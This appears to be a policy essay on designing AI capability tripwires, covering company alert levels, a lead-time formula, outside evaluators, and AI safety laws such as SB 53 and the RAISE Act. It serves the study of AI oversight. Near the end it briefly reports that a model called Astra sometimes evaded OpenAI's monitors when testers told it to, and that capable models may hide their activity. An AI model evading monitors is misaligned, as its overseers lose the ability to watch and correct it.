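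The framework's most useful feature is that it sets an alert below each of these levels. Google runs "early warning" tests and places each alert at the point where a model might reach the full level before the next round of testing, which builds in lead time. In 2024 Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training progress. If it tested less often, it would have to set the alerts lower to get the same protection.

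After an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the full level and draws up a response plan, which internal safety councils review. The alert does not by itself stop development or release. The 2024 version also covered alerts that came before the safeguards were ready. Google would then either put development or release on hold or take other steps, such as designing more precise tests, which would allow it to continue.

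At least two alerts went off in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert for help with cyberattacks. Google judged that a revised model might reach the full level within a few months, planned more frequent tests and sped up work on safeguards. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, reached the alert for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google added safeguards as a precaution while it continued to assess the risk. In November, Gemini 3 Pro again reached the cyberattack alert, but Google concluded that the model had not reached any full level.

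The cyberattack alert gave Google more warning than the few months it had expected, by the company's own judgement. The alert may have been set too low, but an early warning that leads to extra testing and faster preparation does little harm. OpenAI had no formal equivalent. Its High threshold could have served as one, but the company had not finished its rules for Critical by August, even though it had reached High in February.

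### What outsiders could verify

The grades for Google in the table cover its models up to Gemini 3 Pro and do not extend to Gemini 4.

| Stage | OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, 2026 | Google DeepMind's alerts, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed | Yes, but without a standard for the response | Yes, with an alert before each full level |
| Assigned | To an advisory group, with the chief executive deciding | To internal safety councils |
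| Measured | Yes, by staff and an outside company | Yes, mainly by staff |
| Reported | To leaders, and to the public within a day | To the councils, and to the public in documents about each model |
| Acted on | Partly; stricter controls and limited access, but no complete halt | Yes, with more tests and safeguards, though the plans are mostly private |

Outsiders could see when OpenAI announced each step of its response, and users could test which hacking tasks Astra refused. Irregular's results are useful because they include evidence against OpenAI's classification. But OpenAI published those results itself, and it published only a summary of the internal report on which its leaders based the release. Publishing the full report would be unwise because some of the missing material would help attackers, but an auditor with access to it could have checked whether the August security rules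 met a Critical standard and whether OpenAI had written that standard before it resumed the paused work.

Google's alerts are harder to check. Readers of its model documents can learn that an alert went off, but usually not what the response plan required or whether staff completed it. Google has also published these documents late. It released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first document on its safety about three weeks later. Even when an alert gives the company months of lead time, the public may not learn of it until the model is in use.

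## How should AI tripwires be designed in light of this record?

Many of the programmes described so far failed for ordinary reasons, such as a vague sign, no assigned owner or an unfunded response. People who write AI tripwires can avoid many of these failures, and each of the five stages of follow-up suggests a requirement.

For each tripwire, a company should write down a test, the score that triggers the tripwire, and the response before any model comes close to that score. The American pandemic plan of 2006 left out the target for one of its measures. The company should also assign someone to run the tests and someone to declare that the threshold has been reached. In 1973 the National Indications Center was responsible for monitoring but not for issuing warnings.

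Tripwire indicators should be measured on a fixed schedule, even in quiet years, as the Environment Agency has mostly done on the Thames. Reports should include the kind of dissent that never reached Israel's leaders in October 1973. Those responsible should agree on the first response and set aside the money for it before the alarm, as the UN did before the 2020 flood in Bangladesh.

### How early should the alarm sound?

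Safeguards take time to build, so an alarm that sounds at the dangerous level is too late. Suppose that a capability doubles every d months, that safeguards take m months to build, and that the company tests its models every e months. In the worst case, the capability passes the alarm level just after a test, and nobody notices for e months. Building the safeguards then takes another m months. The company therefore has to set the alarm at the level the capability will have reached m + e months before it becomes dangerous:

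alarm level = danger level × 2^(−(m + e)/d)

If d is 4, m is 9 and e is 3, the company needs 12 months. The capability doubles three times in that period, so the alarm must sound at one eighth of the danger level. These numbers are illustrative, but changing them shows which matter most.

| Case | d | m | e | Alarm level, as a share of the danger level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting example | 4 | 9 | 3 | 12.5% |
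| Monthly tests | 4 | 9 | 1 | 18% |
| Safeguards mostly built in advance | 4 | 3 | 3 | 35% |
| Progress twice as fast | 2 | 9 | 3 | 1.6% |

Testing three times as often helps much less than doing most of the work on safeguards beforehand. Some alarms at one eighth of the danger level will be false, for the same reason that most alarms about rare attacks are false, and sometimes progress will stall before the danger arrives. The early alarm should therefore start the work on safeguards rather than stop all development. Development or release should stop at a second threshold if the safeguards aren't ready. With tests every three months, setting m to zero in the formula puts the second threshold at about 59 percent of the danger level.

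The formula fails if progress speeds up. Suppose a company sets its alarm at one eighth of the danger level, expecting the capability to double every four months, but it starts doubling every two. The capability will then reach the danger level six months after passing the alarm level. Up to three of those months may pass before the next test, so the safeguards will be three to six months late.

Progress also comes in jumps, because companies train separate models rather than one that improves a little every day. If one model scores just under the alarm level and the next is four times as capable, the new model starts at about half the danger level. The company then has four months to do work that takes nine. To guard against fourfold jumps, it would also have to divide the alarm level by four, to 1/32 of the danger level.

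A poor measure can do as much damage. If testers bring out only half of what a model can do, the tripwire triggers one doubling late, which is four months in this example. A test with a low ceiling is worse, because it can't distinguish between models that reach the top score. Anthropic ran into this problem with biological weapons, where its test results left it in a zone of ambiguity.

The formula also assumes a scale on which "one eighth of the danger level" means something. METR tried to build one for AI research, as its policy director explains in the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025). Its researchers designed tasks that take people eight hours and found that models did roughly as well on them as people do in their first two hours. Hours can be measured, but a model that matches two hours of an expert's work isn't necessarily a quarter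 of the way to replacing the expert.

Painter expected it to become harder to prove that models lack dangerous abilities, and suggested basing some triggers on incident reports or on how much AI researchers use the models. OpenAI's September 2026 pause had a similar trigger, a failed assumption about internet access, which worked without any estimate of the model's capability.

### Who should watch?

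A company's own staff have the best access to its models and can test them during training, but their employer pays for the response if a tripwire is crossed.

Outsiders also need the time and skill to check what companies publish. Painter worried that companies would release long, detailed evaluations that effectively no one read. People might then mistake an exploratory test for proof that a model lacks an ability. To prove that, testers have to give the model harder and harder tasks until it starts failing, then show that those tasks are a good guide to the danger.

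Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed embedded evaluators, who work for an outside organisation such as METR but have ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether an AI company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside bank employees. Anthropic adopted the idea without waiting for its competitors and agreed in October to an assessment by METR, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

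An embedded evaluator could have settled some questions about OpenAI and Google that outsiders couldn't, such as whether the August security rules met a Critical standard. But good access doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them quickly enough. An evaluator invited by a company is in a weaker position than a bank supervisor, because the company can withdraw the invitation.

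The best arrangement is probably for company staff to run the tests and for embedded evaluators to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, reporting directly to a public agency. The agency would also appoint or license the evaluators, so that a company could not replace one it found inconvenient. However, few people are qualified for the job, and each additional person with access to a model increases the risk that its secrets will leak.

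### What do the new laws require?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks that explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

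| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Open to signatories since 2025 |
| Who chooses the thresholds | The company | The company | The company, for four listed dangers |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | California's emergency services office | A new office in New York's financial regulator | The EU's AI Office |

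Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* is the source for SB 53's deadlines, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* is the source for New York's.

None of the three sets a score at which a company must stop. SB 53 requires large developers to implement the frameworks they publish, according to the California Legislature's summary, so the state can enforce promises that were once voluntary. But developers can still rewrite their frameworks. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* reports that they must review them every year and publish any changes within 30 days. A company that drops a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, has to tell the public but doesn't need anyone's permission. Enforcement may also encourage companies to promise less.

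SB 53's most useful provision for early warning covers models that only the developer's staff can use. Every three months, large developers must send the state an assessment of the catastrophic risks from such use. This is fairly frequent for government reporting, but a capability that doubles every four months would grow by 68 percent between reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that companies can redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets and security, so the public may see less than the state.

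Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, so they are a poor substitute for thresholds, but they can reveal dangers that the thresholds missed. According to IRMI, a publisher of risk and insurance guidance, members of the public in New York will also be able to report incidents, and each report must state whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model.

New York's new office will have broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It may eventually use them to ask for more exact thresholds. But MultiState reports that the final law dropped a requirement for outside audits, so the office will have to rely heavily on what companies tell it.

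The EU code has the most demanding threshold requirements of the three. Signatories define levels of risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under their own written criteria. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. The lead-time formula depends on this forecast, and outsiders could check it later if companies published it.

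### Amodei's plan and OpenAI's limits

On 30 November 2026, Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI separately proposed industry-wide limits. Amodei wanted legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the most advanced development.

Parekh summarises the details in *AI* (2026), a two-part newsletter commentary. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, and again before release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block its training or release. To pace development, a qualified agency would hold back models that reached capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. In September, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power companies use for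 this research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

This plan covers all five stages and gives the final decision to someone who doesn't profit from the model. But it depends on good thresholds, and Amodei's company had revised its threshold for AI research three times in the six months to July.

The speed limit depends less on good tests. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Somebody would still have to decide which models were "significantly more capable", but not how dangerous they were. The wait would also limit how quickly one generation of AI could help produce another, even if the tests missed something important.

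Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, which Häggström (2026) considers hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that AI needs six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days. Both totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with the older models. Anthropic also lets the new model do safety and security work during the 14 days, as Parekh notes, so the wait gives that work a small head start.

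OpenAI's proposal is much less definite. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

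Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair to the proposal as it stands, although the proposal does at least suggest a shared measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity can detect gradual progress before a model has had any specialised training, so it might make a good early alarm. But using it as a final threshold would repeat the mistake of WHO's phase 6, which measured how far a virus had spread but not how severe it was. Two models could predict text equally well even though only one would help a user make a weapon.

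David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company would shape the rules to suit itself. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Sacks had told CBS News in September that safety was up to developers and that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

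The point about small models is weak because Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The point about fixed costs is stronger. Painter knew of companies with fewer than 30 employees that could do frontier research, and one person had told him that meeting the security requirements might mean halting that work and moving the whole team to security. The rules could therefore burden a new competitor far more than Anthropic. New York has adopted two measures that could reduce this problem. It defines a large developer by revenue rather than computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and it charges large developers for the cost of oversight. A federal law could do the same and pay for small companies' tests.

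Amodei has a commercial interest in the rules, but some of his proposals would make things harder for Anthropic. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points, though he thinks Anthropic's own standards are woefully inadequate.

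### Fixed triggers or judgement?

A fixed trigger is more credible than a promise to use good judgement, because the company commits to the response before it knows how much it will lose by following through. Outsiders can also see whether the company kept its word. A fixed trigger is faster too, since nobody has to debate the response during the emergency. OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for dismissing an alarm would be impossible to meet if staff first had to agree on a policy.

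Painter thinks such commitments also change companies from within, because executives hire more people to work on security once they realise that missing safeguards could delay a product. Painter was speaking from experience, but METR had helped companies write these policies and so was not a neutral observer.

The argument for judgement is that a precise trigger can measure the wrong thing, as the growth condition in the World Bank's pandemic bonds did. AI companies face the same difficulty with less experience to guide them. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) points out that nuclear regulators can estimate a limited set of well-understood risks, whereas AI systems that don't yet exist have no past disasters to study. He wants companies to treat their commitments like early versions of a product, and critics to focus less on rigour and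 more on how often companies revise and improve those commitments.

Companies learned from revising their policies, but Karnofsky's approach also made it easy for them to retreat from their commitments. Anthropic would have scored well on how often it revised its policy, even as it dropped its promise to pause.

Fixed triggers also give companies a reason not to declare that a threshold has been reached, as Williams and Freund warned. Letting companies use their judgement instead doesn't remove this incentive, because a company that doesn't want to respond can choose to wait for better evidence.

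The tests, the timetable and the first response should be fixed in advance, because they are fairly cheap and a false alarm does little harm. If a test can't show that a model is below the threshold, the company should treat the threshold as reached, as Anthropic did when it activated ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. Decisions about a long halt require more judgement, and an outside agency should make them because the delay doesn't cost it money.

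Companies also need a way to correct bad thresholds that doesn't let them drop thresholds that become inconvenient. One solution is to let a company tighten a rule immediately but loosen it only after a notice period. The notice period should be at least as long as the time between the alarm and the danger, which was 12 months in the earlier example. Otherwise a company could hear the alarm and cancel the response before it was due. A badly written rule might then bind the company for a year, so an outside agency should be able to approve urgent corrections sooner.

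The same agency could decide when a rival's recklessness allows a company to use an escape clause. Painter thought a company that continued in those circumstances should tell the authorities that the risk was already intolerable and ask them to intervene, but noted that nobody had settled what this would require.

### How far do the earlier cases apply?

The lessons about how people behave in organisations apply fairly directly to AI. Staff who have other jobs will neglect a list of warning indicators whether it concerns pandemics or AI. The lessons about incentives need some adjustment. In most of the earlier cases, the people monitoring the hazard did not create it or earn money from it. AI companies do both, so a record of honest flood forecasts or famine warnings is weak evidence that a company will report honestly on its own model.

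Competition makes the problem worse. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage. The chip industry's roadmap is a partial counterexample, since rivals shared their forecasts for more than two decades. But they did so because the roadmap helped them all move faster. Each company could gain an advantage by cheating on an agreement to slow down, so such an agreement, unlike the roadmap, needs outside inspection.

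A capable AI model may also be able to hide what it is doing, as a military opponent can. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. Grabo's warning that analysts will detect only a fraction of an enemy's preparations therefore applies better to AI than the experience of monitoring the Thames does.

AI companies have an advantage over almost everyone else in this record in that they can stop training a model, and a government with the right powers could make them stop. The Environment Agency can't stop the sea from rising, and American analysts could not order Soviet divisions back to barracks.

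Speed is the hardest difference to overcome. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the amended law takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A capability that doubled every four months would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months. Test scores written into a law would probably be out of date before it took effect. A legislature would do better to specify who must test, how often, who receives the results and who can stop the work, and to let an agency update the scores.
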